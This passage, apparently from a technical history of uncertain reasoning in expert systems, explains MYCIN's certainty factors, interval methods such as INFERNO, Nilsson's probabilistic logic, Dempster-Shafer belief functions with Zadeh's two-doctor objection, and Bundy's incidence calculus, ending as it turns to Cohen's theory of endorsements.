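MYCIN chose which rules to try by working backwards from a goal, but it could pass certainty factors only from a rule's premise to its conclusion. Its rules therefore had to run from evidence to hypotheses. In medicine, the evidence is usually an effect and the hypothesis its cause, so most rules took the form "if symptom, then disease". Heckerman cites research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman which found that people are usually more comfortable judging from cause to effect. Physicians, for example, prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom.

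One reason, Max Henrion suggested, is that how often a disease produces a symptom is a fairly stable property of the disease. How strongly the symptom points to the disease also depends on how common that disease and others with the same symptom are.

Suppose Holmes moves to a region where the chance of an earthquake on any night is .1 instead of .01. Burglaries and earthquakes still always set off his alarm, so an expert who had stated those two facts would not need to change them. But the alarm now sounds on 10% of the nights without a burglary, so the likelihood ratio for the rule from alarm to burglary drops from 100 to 10, and its certainty factor from .99 to .9. The probability of a burglary when the alarm sounds drops from .50 to .09.

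Adding rules in the other direction would not by itself solve this, because belief could then travel in a circle. Suppose Watson's call gives the alarm a factor of .5. The rule from alarm to burglary, with a factor of .99, would give burglary a factor of .495. A rule from burglary back to the alarm, also with a factor of .99, would contribute another .49, and merging this with the original .5 would raise the alarm to about .75, even though nobody has supplied new evidence. A second trip would raise the number again.

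Designers therefore blocked such loops. Van der Gaag notes that EMYCIN, the general-purpose version of MYCIN, prevented circular chains of reasoning. Quinlan found that most systems passed belief only from the evidence towards the final hypotheses. This stopped a belief from reinforcing itself, but it also meant that a user could not assume a hypothesis and ask what evidence to expect. A geologist, for example, could not assume that a site had copper and ask how likely the rock was to be stained.

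## Using intervals and belief functions instead of single numbers

Quinlan's own program, INFERNO, removed the restriction that inference run in only one direction. It stored a lower and an upper limit on each proposition's probability, and assumed no relationships between propositions except those the user supplied. When two pieces of evidence supported the same proposition, the program kept the tighter limit instead of adding their support together. Limits could still sometimes push each other up in an endless loop, so Quinlan stopped a change from travelling back to the proposition where it had started.

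### Working with lower and upper limits

Every proposition in INFERNO starts with a probability range of 0 to 1. In one of Quinlan's examples, C means "A and B", and the user puts the probability of C between .55 and .65. A and B are each at least as probable as C, so the program raises their lower limits to .55. The user then enters a probability of .9 for B. A can be true without C only when B is false, which has a probability of .1, so the program reasons from the conclusion C back to its premise A and lowers A's upper limit to .75 (.65 + .1).

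Ranges can also expose contradictions. Quinlan used INFERNO to rerun a published case from AL/X, a system that used PROSPECTOR's method, about a shutdown on an oil rig. The user had entered that a test had almost certainly found no fault in the pressure controller. Under the rules, this implied that high pressure had not shut down the separator, but the user had also entered that it had. INFERNO reported the conflict and listed ten ways to remove it. The first, which changed the inputs least, raised the probability that the test had found a fault from almost 0 to .204. With this change, the leading explanation had a probability between .80 and .88. AL/X, which could not detect the conflict, had calculated .91.

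The price of making no assumptions is that the ranges soon become wide. This is what happens when a program uses "and" to join propositions that each have a probability of .7:

| Number of propositions | Range without assumptions | Probability if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | .4 to .7 | .49 |
| 3 | .1 to .7 | .34 |
| 4 | 0 to .7 | .24 |

A surgeon who reads ".1 to .7" learns that the evidence is inconclusive, which a single figure of .34 would not show. But the range gives little help in deciding whether to operate. INFERNO let users narrow the range by declaring propositions independent, but it used each declaration only for the compound sentence it was attached to. Suppose B has a probability of at least .8 when A is true, and the user has declared A and B independent to calculate the probability of "A and B". Then B must have a probability of at least .8 whether or not A is true, but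 INFERNO could not draw this conclusion.

Ranges can be too wide even when the relation between two sentences is obvious. If A has a probability of .7, "not A" has .3, and the usual limits for "and" put "A and not A" between 0 and .3. The range includes the correct value, 0, but is too wide because once the program has calculated a number for "not A", it treats it like any other sentence with a probability of .3.

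Ceberio, Kreinovich and colleagues, in *Interval-Type and Affine Arithmetic-Type Techniques for Handling Uncertainty in Expert Systems*, gave a worse example. "(A and B) or (A and not B)" means the same as A, so if A and B each have a probability of .6, its probability is also .6. A program that works through it one connective at a time gets a range of .2 to 1.

In *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, a paper from the 1980s, Haddawy and Frisch (2013) proposed similar rules for calculating probability ranges. A program can stop applying the rules at any time and still have a correct range. If one chain of rules puts a conclusion's probability between .3 and .9 and another puts it between .2 and .8, both ranges are correct, so the probability lies between .3 and .8. But Haddawy and Frisch acknowledged that their rules could never use the fact that two sentences contradict each other.

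As a repair, Ceberio and colleagues suggested storing ranges for combinations of sentences as well as for single ones. If a program records that A and "not A" are never true together, it correctly gives "A or not A" a probability of 1. Some ranges are still too wide when the program stores only pairs. Storing triples makes them exact, but the calculation time can then grow exponentially with the length of the sentence. Ceberio and colleagues therefore proposed using only a few of the stored ranges at once, which is faster but can leave the final range wider than necessary.

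### Nilsson's probabilistic logic

In *Probabilistic Logic* (1986), Nils Nilsson, one of PROSPECTOR's designers, found the narrowest correct range for a sentence's probability by considering all the sentences together. He started from possible worlds, each a complete way things could be, in which every sentence is either true or false. As in a joint distribution, the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

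Suppose Mr Holmes gives "the alarm is sounding" a probability of .7 and "if the alarm is sounding, there has been a burglary" a probability of .9. There are four kinds of world:

| Alarm | Burglary | "If alarm, then burglary" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | .6 |
| Yes | No | False | .1 |
| No | Yes | True | x |
| No | No | True | .3 - x |

The rule is false only in the second row, so that row must have a probability of .1. The two rows with an alarm add up to .7, which leaves .6 for the first. The last two rows share the remaining .3, but nothing determines how. The probability of a burglary is .6 + x, so it lies between .6 and .9. In general, where P is the premise and Q the conclusion:

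p(if P then Q) + p(P) - 1 ≤ p(Q) ≤ p(if P then Q)

For larger problems, a computer can find the two limits by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a sum whose terms must satisfy linear equations and inequalities. The method handles the earlier examples correctly. No possible world makes "A and not A" true, so its probability is exactly 0. "(A and B) or (A and not B)" is true in the same worlds as A, so the two have the same probability.

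The "if" in this example is the "if" of elementary logic, so the rule is true whenever the alarm is silent. If the alarm sounds on only 1% of nights, the rule has a probability of at least .99, even if alarms and burglaries are unrelated. An expert who says "if the alarm is sounding, there has probably been a burglary" more likely means a conditional probability, and *Probabilistic Deduction* (2022) cites an argument that this reading is more reasonable in practice. Linear programming can also handle conditional probabilities. If the probability of a burglary given the alarm is .9, the first row has a probability of .9 × .7, or .63, and the probability of a burglary lies between .63 and .93.

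The method becomes impractical as sentences are added, because L sentences can produce as many as 2^L kinds of world. A dozen sentences can produce 4,096, about the size at which Nilsson thought the full calculation impractical, and twenty can produce more than a million. The program must also first find out which combinations of true and false are consistent. Haddawy and Frisch pointed out that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. For sentences containing "all" and "some", no method is certain to finish. *Probabilistic Deduction* still describes the amount of computation as a key shortcoming of this kind of approach.

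Nilsson suggested several shortcuts. One was to include only the worlds that fit the given probabilities most closely. Another was to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, which adds the least information to what the user supplied. In the alarm example, this splits the unexplained .3 equally and gives a burglary a probability of .75. The result is again a single number, and it can depend on how someone words the problem. Quinlan noted that a proposition about which nothing is known gets a probability of .5, but .25 if someone describes it as the conjunction of two unknown propositions.

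A range distinguishes ignorance from a well-founded probability of 1/2. In Nilsson's example, a treatment that doctors have good reason to think works in half of all cases has a range from .5 to .5, while a treatment they know nothing about has a range from 0 to 1.

### Masses, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory also produces two numbers for each proposition, but it calculates them from the evidence differently. The statistician Arthur Dempster laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in 1976.

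Dubois, in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*, used the example of an opinion poll that accepts vague answers. Suppose 100 voters must choose between Ann, Bob and Carol (the figures are invented):

| Answer | Voters | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | .40 |
| Ann or Bob | 25 | .25 |
| Carol | 20 | .20 |
| No opinion | 15 | .15 |

A mass is a number attached to a set of possibilities. It measures the evidence that supports that set without favouring any particular member. The masses add up to 1, and "no opinion" counts as the set of all three candidates. The theory then defines two quantities for any hypothesis:

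- Belief is the total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside the hypothesis.
- Plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap with it.

The belief in Ann is .40 and her plausibility is .80, because 40 voters have committed to her and another 40 might still choose her. The belief in Bob is 0 and his plausibility is .40. The belief in "Ann or Bob" is .65, more than the sum of the beliefs in Ann and Bob, because 25 voters support the pair without choosing between them.

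In the poll, belief and plausibility are limits on a real proportion, which is how Dempster understood them. Shafer and Smets applied the theory to single pieces of uncertain evidence, such as the word of a witness, where belief need not be a limit on an unknown true probability. In the earlier example of Fred's remark about the streets, "slippery" gets a mass of .8. The .2 probability that Fred was careless goes to the set "slippery or not slippery", because a careless remark is no evidence either way.

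Masses preserve some of the connections between sentences that are lost when each sentence is given a separate range. No possibility makes "Ann wins and Ann does not win" true, so its belief and plausibility are both 0. Bundy's objection therefore applies to programs that keep only these two numbers for each sentence and discard the masses.

Keeping track of all the masses can take a lot of computation. A joint distribution over three yes-or-no propositions needs only seven numbers, but the eight combinations of truth values form 255 non-empty sets, each of which could have its own mass. Parsons and Hunter described several ways to reduce the work in *A Review of Uncertainty Handling Formalisms*. For example, after MYCIN, Shortliffe and Jean Gordon found a fast approximation for hypotheses that form a hierarchy, such as families of bacteria and the species within them.

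### Dempster's rule of combination

When two sources give evidence about the same question, Dempster's rule combines their masses. Parsons and Hunter illustrated it with four car makers, Nissan, Toyota, GM and Chrysler, competing to dominate a new market. One expert gives a mass of .4 to the Japanese companies, Nissan and Toyota, and leaves .6 on all four. Another gives .8 to the set of Toyota, GM and Chrysler and leaves .2 on all four.

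The rule takes each set from the first expert with each set from the second, finds the companies they have in common, and multiplies the two masses:

| | Second expert: Toyota, GM or Chrysler (.8) | Second expert: any of the four (.2) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: Nissan or Toyota (.4) | Toyota: .32 | Nissan or Toyota: .08 |
| First expert: any of the four (.6) | Toyota, GM or Chrysler: .48 | Any of the four: .12 |

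Neither expert singled out Toyota, but together they give it a belief of .32. Its plausibility is 1, since every set in the table includes it. Nissan has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of .20.

Sometimes two sets have nothing in common. If one expert had named only Nissan and the other only GM, they could not both be right. Dempster's rule discards the mass of such pairs and divides the remaining masses by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This division, called normalization, became the most disputed part of the theory.

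### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979 Zadeh raised a now famous objection to normalization. Two doctors examine the same patient, and *Zadeh Example*, a later defence of Dempster's rule, gives their opinions as follows:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | .99 | 0 | .01 |
| Second doctor | 0 | .99 | .01 |

The doctors can agree only on a tumour, and the product of their two masses for it is .01 × .01, or .0001. Dempster's rule discards the other .9999 and divides .0001 by itself. The result is a belief of 1 that the patient has a brain tumour, although both doctors thought this very unlikely.

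The combined belief in the tumour would still be 1 if each doctor had given it any other positive mass, such as .5 or one in a million. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes a more general version of the example with the same defect.

One reply is that the problem lies in the inputs. The first doctor gave a mass of 0 to both concussion and the set of all three diseases, which amounts to ruling concussion out. The second doctor ruled out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, only a tumour remains, and Bayes' theorem would give the same answer from evidence that ruled out the same two diseases.

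Real doctors are rarely that certain, and the theory can represent their fallibility just as it represents Fred's carelessness. If each doctor has a 10% chance of knowing nothing useful about the case, a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to the set of all three diseases. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about .47 each and a tumour about .01, which is much more sensible.

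Smets's version of the theory instead omits normalization, so the .9999 stays on the empty set, which contains no diseases, and a tumour keeps its mass of .0001. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* explains that Smets was allowing for an "open world", in which the true answer may be missing from the list. A large mass on the empty set is therefore a sign that something is wrong, though it does not suggest a diagnosis. *Evidence as Opinions of Experts* (2013) also argues that the rule can do without normalization.

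*Zadeh Example* keeps Dempster's rule but describes the problem as a small network. This gives the same result as assuming that at least one doctor is right, but not necessarily both. About .98 of the mass goes to "meningitis or concussion", which seems a fair summary of what the two doctors said.

Other defenders justified the original rule directly. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) proves that it is the only rule that follows from two fairly simple assumptions about how to combine evidence.

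*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) explained the theory in terms of database tables. Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, used this idea to test whether two sources can be combined at all. The test uses a table with a row for each patient and a column for each source, in which each entry lists the diseases that the source considers possible for that patient. The sources can be combined only if some such table fits both sets of masses and the two entries in every row have a disease in common. The two doctors fail this test, because a row with meningitis in the first column can have only concussion or a tumour in the second.

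This test seems too strict. If every entry names a single disease, the two columns must be identical, so two sources cannot be combined if their probabilities differ. The test would rule out combining a source that favours a disease by 2 to 1 with one that opposes it by 2 to 1, although most people would call that an ordinary disagreement. Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, interpreted the masses as conditional distributions and argued that Zadeh's restriction does not apply to them.

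Most of these replies make different assumptions about the doctors: that both are right, that either may know nothing, that at least one is right, or that both may have missed the true disease. The six numbers in the table don't show which assumption is correct, so whoever builds the program also has to know something about the doctors.

### Sources that share their information

Using Dempster's rule also requires knowing how the sources are related. *Generalizing the Dempster-Shafer Theory to Fuzzy Sets* (2013) breaks the rule into three steps: finding what the sources have in common, multiplying their probabilities, and normalizing. The multiplication is correct only if the sources are independent. *The Logical Foundations Of Evidential Reasoning* derives a more general form of the rule from probability theory, but the derivation also requires assuming independence.

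The car maker example shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose the .4 and the .8 are the probabilities that the first and second experts' information is reliable. The evidence points to Toyota alone when both are reliable. The probability of this is .32 if the experts are independent, .4 if the second is always reliable when the first is, and .2 if they are reliable together as seldom as possible. The values .2 and .4 are again the limits for "A and B", except that A and B are now statements about the experts instead of the cars.

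Some designers tried to avoid the problem by using Dempster's rule selectively. Quinlan described a system by Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler that applied the rule to readings directly from sensors. When several conclusions from earlier steps supported the same hypothesis, the system used only the strongest. This avoids counting shared evidence twice, but it also throws away independent evidence.

When two sources support the same hypothesis with masses x and y, Dempster's rule gives it a belief of x + y - xy, as MYCIN's formula did for certainty factors. If the radio, television and newspaper reports about Chernobyl each have a mass of .9, the combined belief is .999, even if all three came from one telephone interview. Nothing in the reports counts against the claim, so its plausibility is 1, and the gap between belief and plausibility, which represents ignorance, is .001. If all three reports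 came from the same interview, the belief should be .9 and the gap .1, so the program would understate its ignorance by a factor of 100.

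## Incidence calculus, which attaches sets of possible worlds to sentences

Three reports from one interview mislead a program because the number .9 does not show which circumstances would make each report wrong. Bundy's incidence calculus keeps this information by attaching to every sentence the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and it calculates a probability only at the end. Nilsson also defined probabilities by possible worlds, but stored only a number for each sentence. Liu (1995), in *Extended Incidence Calculus and Its Comparison with Related Theories*, considered this the main difference between the two methods.

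### Calculating with sets

Bundy called the set of worlds in which a sentence is true its incidence. Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 10. A is true in worlds 1 to 5, and B is true in worlds 4 to 8. The program finds the incidence of a compound sentence as follows:

| Sentence | Rule | Incidence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | Worlds outside A's set | 6 to 10 | .5 |
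| A and B | Worlds in both sets | 4 and 5 | .2 |
| A or B | Worlds in at least one set | 1 to 8 | .8 |
| A and A | Worlds in both sets | 1 to 5 | .5 |
| A and not A | Worlds in both sets | None | 0 |

The probability of A given B is the share of B's worlds in which A is also true. A is true in two of B's five worlds, so the probability is .4.

The connectives are truth-functional because the set for a compound sentence depends only on the sets for its parts. This doesn't contradict the coin proof, which applies to numbers. "Heads" and "not heads" have the same probability but different sets, so the program can distinguish them.

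Sets of worlds also give the right probabilities in the two-coin example, where pairwise correlations were not enough. There are four worlds, one for each result of the two tosses. "The first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads" and "the coins match" are all true together in only one world, so their conjunction has probability 1/4. If "the coins differ" replaces "the coins match", the three sentences are never all true in the same world, so the probability is 0.

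Two sentences are independent when their sets of worlds overlap by the amount expected by chance. A and B each have probability .5, so their overlap would need probability .5 × .5, or .25. That is two and a half of the ten equally likely worlds, so A and B cannot be exactly independent here. They could be in a larger sample, or if the worlds had unequal probabilities, which Bundy permitted.

For sentences with "all" and "some", the calculus gives only limits on the set of worlds where they are true. "Every patient on the ward is infected" can be true only in worlds where "Mrs Smith is infected" is true. "Some patient is infected" is true in all the worlds where Mrs Smith is infected, and perhaps in others. Bundy did not find this surprising, since "all" and "some" are not truth-functional in ordinary logic either.

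A computer can store an incidence as a string of bits, with a 1 for each world in the set and a 0 for each world outside it. A becomes 1111100000 and B becomes 0001111100. Processors have built-in operations that combine two such strings bit by bit, so they can quickly calculate "A and B" as 0001100000. Bundy suggested strings of about 100 bits. Longer strings give more accurate probabilities but take more space and time.

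### Drawing conclusions from incomplete sets

An expert system's facts and rules rarely determine the exact set of worlds for every sentence. Suppose A is true in worlds 1 to 5, and "if A then B" is true in worlds 4 to 10, with "if" in the sense of elementary logic. B must be true in worlds 4 and 5, where both hold, and false in worlds 1 to 3, where the rule fails. B could be true or false in each of worlds 6 to 10, so its probability is between .2 and .7.

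Nilsson's formula gives the same limits from the two probabilities alone. Sets can give tighter limits when a second rule bears on B. Suppose C is true in worlds 7 to 9, and "if C then B" is true everywhere except world 9. B must then also be true in worlds 7 and 8 and false in world 9. Together, the two rules make B true in four worlds and false in four, so its probability is between .4 and .6. A program with only the four probabilities could do no better than .2 to .7, because those probabilities do not determine whether the two rules support B in the same worlds.

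If the second rule had again supported B only in worlds 4 and 5, the lower limit would have stayed at .2. Taking the union of the two sets counts shared worlds once, whereas MYCIN's formula adds support whether or not the evidence overlaps. Bundy compared the two methods and called MYCIN's ad hoc.

Bundy's inference engine, the Legal Assignment Finder, automates this reasoning. It keeps two sets of worlds for each sentence. The lower bound contains the worlds where the sentence must be true, and the upper bound contains those where it may be true. If the user says nothing about a sentence, its lower bound starts empty and its upper bound starts with every world. The engine has four rules for "not" and six each for "and", "or" and "if", which work both from parts to compounds and from compounds to parts.

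One of the rules for "and" lowers the upper bound of A:

new upper(A) = old upper(A) ∩ [upper(A and B) ∪ worlds outside lower(B)]

The symbol ∩ means the worlds in both sets, and ∪ means the worlds in either. The rule follows from considering any world in which A is true:

- If B is true there too, then "A and B" is true, so the world belongs to upper(A and B).
- If B is false there, the world cannot belong to lower(B), which contains only worlds where B must be true.
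- Either way, the world is in the set in square brackets. It is also in the old upper bound of A, so it must be in the overlap of the two.

Suppose there are ten equally likely worlds. A can be true only in worlds 1 to 6, B must be true in worlds 4 to 8, and "A and B" can be true only in worlds 4 and 5. Wherever A is true, either "A and B" is true or B is false, so A can be true only in worlds 4 and 5 or in the worlds where B can be false, which are 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10. World 6 is in neither group, so the engine removes it from A's upper bound, which lowers A's maximum probability from .6 to .5. INFERNO used the numerical version of this rule when it reasoned back from a conclusion to a premise. Here it would add the probabilities of the two groups, .2 and .5, to get a limit of .7, and so would keep its existing limit of .6.

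Each useful step removes a world from an upper bound or adds one to a lower bound, so the process eventually stops. If the engine derives that a sentence must be true in a world where it cannot be true, the user's information is contradictory. Sometimes the rules miss a conclusion that follows from the information. For example, if "A or B" and "A or not B" are both true in world 1, then A must be true there, but the rules cannot derive this from either sentence alone while B is unknown. The engine then considers two cases, one where B is true in world 1 and one where it is false, and finds that A is true in both.

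Bundy's follow-up paper, *Correctness criteria of some algorithms for uncertain reasoning using incidence calculus* (1986), proves that the algorithms are sound and complete. *On the completeness of incidence calculus* (Wang, Wong and Yao, 1996) later proved that the inference rules are complete. *Interval Structure* (Wong, Wang and Yao, 2013), which dates from 1992, explains that completeness means the rules produce the tightest possible bounds whenever the user's information is consistent. Any tighter bounds would rule out some assignment of sets that fits everything the user has said.

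These proofs do not cover speed, and splitting into cases can take exponentially long because, even with a single world, the engine has to determine whether a collection of sentences can all be true together. This is the NP-complete problem that Haddawy and Frisch pointed out in Nilsson's method.

### The argument about storage

Bundy also argued that incidences could take less space than probabilities. A numeric program needs about 2^n probabilities to answer every question about n propositions. Bundy allowed 10 bits for each decimal digit, so storing these probabilities to m digits takes 10 × m × 2^n bits. With incidences, a sample of 10^m worlds is enough to express a probability to m digits. Each proposition then needs a string of 10^m bits, so n propositions need n × 10^m bits.

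For twenty propositions and two-digit accuracy, storing incidences takes 2,000 bits and storing probabilities takes about 21 million. The second figure assumes ten bits per digit, but even with four, which are enough, probabilities would need more than 8 million bits.

The comparison is unfair because the two methods store different amounts of information. Twenty propositions have 1,048,576 combinations of truth values. A sample of 100 worlds can include at most 100 of them, and gives the rest a probability of 0.

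A numeric program could save just as much space by making the same approximation. The twenty strings form a grid in which each of the 20 rows is the incidence of a proposition and each of the 100 columns is a complete combination of truth values. A program that stored the columns as a list and gave each a probability of 1/100 would have a joint distribution in the same 2,000 bits. The saving therefore comes from using a small sample, not from attaching sets to sentences.

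The missing combinations matter most when the evidence is rare. Suppose someone chooses the 100 worlds at random and a finding occurs in one patient in 1,000. There is about a 90% chance that none of the worlds includes it. If a patient then has this finding, the program can't calculate the probability of a disease, because it would have to divide zero by zero.

Combinations of common findings cause the same trouble. Ten yes-or-no findings have 1,024 combinations, so a sample of 100 worlds lacks at least 924 of them. Even if a patient's findings match five equally likely worlds, every probability the program calculates for that patient is a multiple of .2.

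Bundy thought that more than two digits would be spurious accuracy, because experts' estimates are usually subjective. That is reasonable for a single estimate, such as how often a disease causes fever. But a program may need many more worlds to represent an unusual patient, and each extra digit makes every string ten times as long. Giving the worlds unequal probabilities would let a rare combination have its own world, but someone would have to decide in advance which rare combinations to include.

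### Where the sets come from

Hospital records could supply incidences directly. Each past patient would be a world, and the incidence of "has a fever" would be the set of patients who had one. Nobody would have to estimate how fever relates to other symptoms, because the records show which patients had both. Bundy, who credited this idea to Richard O'Keefe, noted that it assumes the records cover every kind of case.

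Experts could also choose the sets themselves. Bundy imagined showing them a few meaningful possibilities, such as the days of the week, or a screen divided into squares, while a program checked their choices for contradictions. People often object to giving numbers for uncertainty, but Bundy did not know whether they would find sets easier and said this needed experiments.

If experts supply only probabilities, the program has to find sets that fit them, and there are usually many. In Liu's example, there are ten equally likely worlds and two sentences, with probabilities of .8 and .2. The first sentence is true in eight of the ten worlds, which can be chosen in 45 ways. The second is true in two, which also gives 45 ways. That makes 2,025 possible assignments, which disagree about how probable it is that both sentences are true:

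| Probability that both are true | Number of assignments |
|---|---|
| .2 | 1,260 |
| .1 | 720 |
| 0 | 45 |

The average over all 2,025 assignments is .16, the product of .8 and .2, so picking one at random amounts, on average, to assuming independence. Turning the expert's two numbers into sets adds no information about how the sentences are related. Bundy's papers discuss using correlations as well, if the expert can provide them.

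Bundy, McLean and Liu (1995), in *Assignment methods for incidence calculus*, treated the task as a search through a tree of possible assignments. One of their methods explored the tree in a fixed order, the other made some choices at random, and both were slow. Liu reports a test of the first method with six sentences and ten worlds. It found a solution on its sixth attempt when it began with the longest conjunction, but took 52 attempts and nearly seven times as long when it began with the single propositions. Much of the effort could also go into assignments that differed only in how the worlds were numbered.

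A more serious problem is that a single solution can look more certain than the information justifies. In the same test, the probabilities were:

- A: .8
- B: .6
- C: .5
- A and C: .4
- B and C: .2
- A and B and C: .2

These figures allow "A and B" to have any probability from .5 to .6. With ten equally likely worlds, one valid assignment gives .5 and another .6. A program that stops at the first solution will report one of these as if it were the only answer. Linear programming would find the whole range.

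Liu, McBryan and Bundy (1998), in *The Method of Assigning Incidences*, avoided the search by creating worlds only as they were needed. One of their examples involves a week in which rain has a probability of 4/7, wind 3/7, and both together 2/7. The method starts with the most specific sentence:

1. It creates a world with probability 2/7 for "rain and wind".
2. Rain needs 4/7 and already has 2/7, so the method creates a second world with probability 2/7 for rain.
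3. Wind needs 3/7 and already has 2/7, so it creates a third world with probability 1/7 for wind.
4. The remaining 2/7 goes to a fourth world, which supports neither.

This method needs at most one more world than there are sentences. Liu's program solved a problem with seven sentences in about a second, and the order of the sentences did not affect the result.

However, the method needs a probability for "rain and wind" as well as for rain and wind separately. In general, it needs one for every conjunction of the sentences, unless the conjunction is impossible, which could mean more than a million numbers for twenty sentences. If one is missing, Liu suggested trying several values and rejecting any that make the probabilities of the worlds add up to more than 1. This may still leave a range of values, as it does for "A and B" in the earlier test.

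### The connection with Dempster-Shafer theory

The lower and upper bounds in incidence calculus resemble belief and plausibility in Dempster-Shafer theory. In a 1990 paper, *On Some Equivalence Relations Between Incidence Calculus and Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Corrêa da Silva and Bundy (2013) compared the two theories using an example about coats. A person owns two blue coats, both single-breasted, and two grey coats, one single-breasted and one double-breasted. A fair coin decides the colour, but nobody knows how the person then chooses between the two coats. The question is how likely the person is to wear a single-breasted coat.

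The Dempster-Shafer solution has four worlds, one for each coat. The blue pair and the grey pair each have a probability of .5, but the individual coats have no probabilities. The incidence calculus solution has only two worlds, "blue" and "grey", each with a probability of .5. "The coat is single-breasted" is true in the blue world, but the available information does not settle whether it is true in the grey one. Both methods put the probability that the coat is single-breasted between .5 and 1.

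Corrêa da Silva and Bundy proved that a user can always translate a problem from incidence calculus into Dempster-Shafer theory and get the same range for every sentence. Their translation in the other direction works only if each set of worlds with a known probability corresponds to some sentence. Both results apply to languages with a finite number of propositions.

Wong and colleagues showed that replacing the tightest lower and upper bounds with their probabilities always produces a belief and a plausibility. Conversely, every belief function can be derived from sets of worlds in this way. A belief of .5 is therefore the probability of a lower bound whose list of worlds has been discarded.

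Liu found that Bundy's original axioms could not represent some kinds of ignorance. Suppose a forecaster knows that it will rain on Monday and Tuesday, that it will be windy on Wednesday, and that it will be rainy or windy on Thursday, but doesn't know which. The set for "rain or wind" should contain all four days, but Bundy's rule for "or" takes the union of the sets for rain and wind, which leaves out Thursday.

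Liu therefore kept the rule for "and" but dropped the requirements for "or" and "not". The generalized calculus can represent any evidence that Dempster-Shafer theory can, but it gives up full truth-functionality, the property Bundy designed the calculus to have. The forecaster must supply the set for "rain or wind" separately, because a program cannot work it out from the sets for "rain" and "wind".

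### Combining evidence that overlaps

Liu also added a rule for combining sources, which works directly on their sets of worlds. It can represent the overlap between the reports about Chernobyl. Suppose each underlying source is reliable in nine out of ten equally likely worlds. If one interview lies behind all three reports, each report supports "thousands have died" in the same nine worlds, so the combined belief is .9. If there are several independent sources, the program forms every combination of their worlds and finds those in which at least one source is reliable:

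| Where the reports came from | Combinations of worlds | Combinations with a reliable source | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 1,000 | 999 | .999 |
| One interview for radio and television, a separate source for the newspaper | 100 | 99 | .99 |
| One interview for all three | 10 | 9 | .9 |

Dempster's rule would give .999 in every row. Liu proved that the two methods agree when the sources are independent. Liu's rule also normalizes, so it does not by itself resolve the dispute about Zadeh's two doctors.

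Using Liu's rule requires knowing how the sources are related. The rule works if the sources share one set of possible worlds, or if their sets are different and independent. Liu had no general method for sources whose sets are different but dependent, unless someone could find a common set to replace them.

Liu illustrated this difficulty with a puzzle discussed by Pearl. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be condemned, and each is equally likely. Prisoner A asks a guard, who knows the verdict, to give a letter to another prisoner who will go free. The guard says he gave it to B. A now thinks his chance of being condemned has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, because only he and C are left.

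The verdict and the guard's answer are related, since the guard never gives the letter to the condemned prisoner. A common set of worlds has to include both:

| Condemned | Guard gives the letter to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/6 |
| A | C | 1/6 |
| B | C | 1/3 |
| C | B | 1/3 |

B receives the letter in the first and last worlds, which have a total probability of 1/2. A is condemned in only one of them, with a probability of 1/6, so his chance is still 1/3, which is Pearl's answer. But the table's probabilities depend on the guard choosing at random when B and C are both going free. If he always chose B in that case, the first world would have a probability of 1/3 and the second 0, and A's chance really would be 1/2. The calculation is easy once the sets exist, but whoever builds them must know how the guard chooses.

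Bundy had implemented some of the calculus by 1985 and wanted to test it further. Much of the later work was theoretical. The mathematics database MaRDI lists six works that cite *Correctness criteria of some algorithms for uncertain reasoning using incidence calculus*, on subjects such as completeness, assignment methods and deduction in probabilistic logic. Liu proved that the extended calculus can do the same work as an assumption-based truth maintenance system, a program that records the assumptions each conclusion depends on.

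## Recording the reasons for a belief instead of a number

Incidence calculus records the possible worlds in which a sentence is true. In the 1980s several researchers proposed recording the reasons for believing a sentence, in a form a program could examine. Paul Cohen, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts (not the Stanley Cohen who worked on MYCIN), called his version the theory of endorsements.

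*Theory of Endorsement and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Cohen, David and colleagues, 1987) compared a degree of belief to a ranking of animals by nastiness. Sharks come near the top and koalas at the bottom, but anyone who has to handle the animals needs to know what makes each one nasty. Evidence can likewise be weak because a sensor is faulty, the evidence is irrelevant or there is too little of it. A single number does not distinguish these cases, although each calls for a different response.

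Their main example was a patient whose chest pain could come from either angina, which is a heart condition, or a spasm of the oesophagus. A doctor investigates angina first because it is more dangerous, whether or not it is more probable. They accepted that other tasks depend on probabilities. For instance, people searching a jungle for a crashed plane should start where the plane is most likely to be.

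The angina example is a good argument against mixing danger into a degree of belief, as MYCIN's builders did. It is a weaker argument against probability, because decision theory keeps the probability of each outcome separate from how good or bad that outcome would be, and then weighs one by the other.

### How endorsements work

An endorsement is a label that records a reason to believe or disbelieve something. Cohen's first program, SOLOMON, gave investment advice and attached endorsements to five kinds of thing:

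- Rules: one condition of this rule may be too restrictive.
- Data: people's statements about their own tolerance of risk are often conservative.
- Tasks: this task is worth doing because it may corroborate a conclusion.
- Conclusions: other evidence corroborates this conclusion.
- Attempts to resolve uncertainty: the program reached this conclusion only by dropping a condition.

SOLOMON used the labels to decide whether a conclusion was good enough for a particular purpose. A used-car salesman's word might be good enough for last night's football score, but not for the condition of a car he is selling. MYCIN, by contrast, applied the same threshold of .2 to everything.

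At first, a conclusion inherited every endorsement of its premises. Cohen and colleagues found this rule flawed because a reason to doubt a premise is not always a reason to doubt the conclusion, and because the lists of endorsements grew long after only a few steps of inference.

A later program, HMMM, used more specific rules. It tried to work out which of several known plans a computer user was carrying out. The original example labels the steps with letters, but office tasks make it easier to follow:

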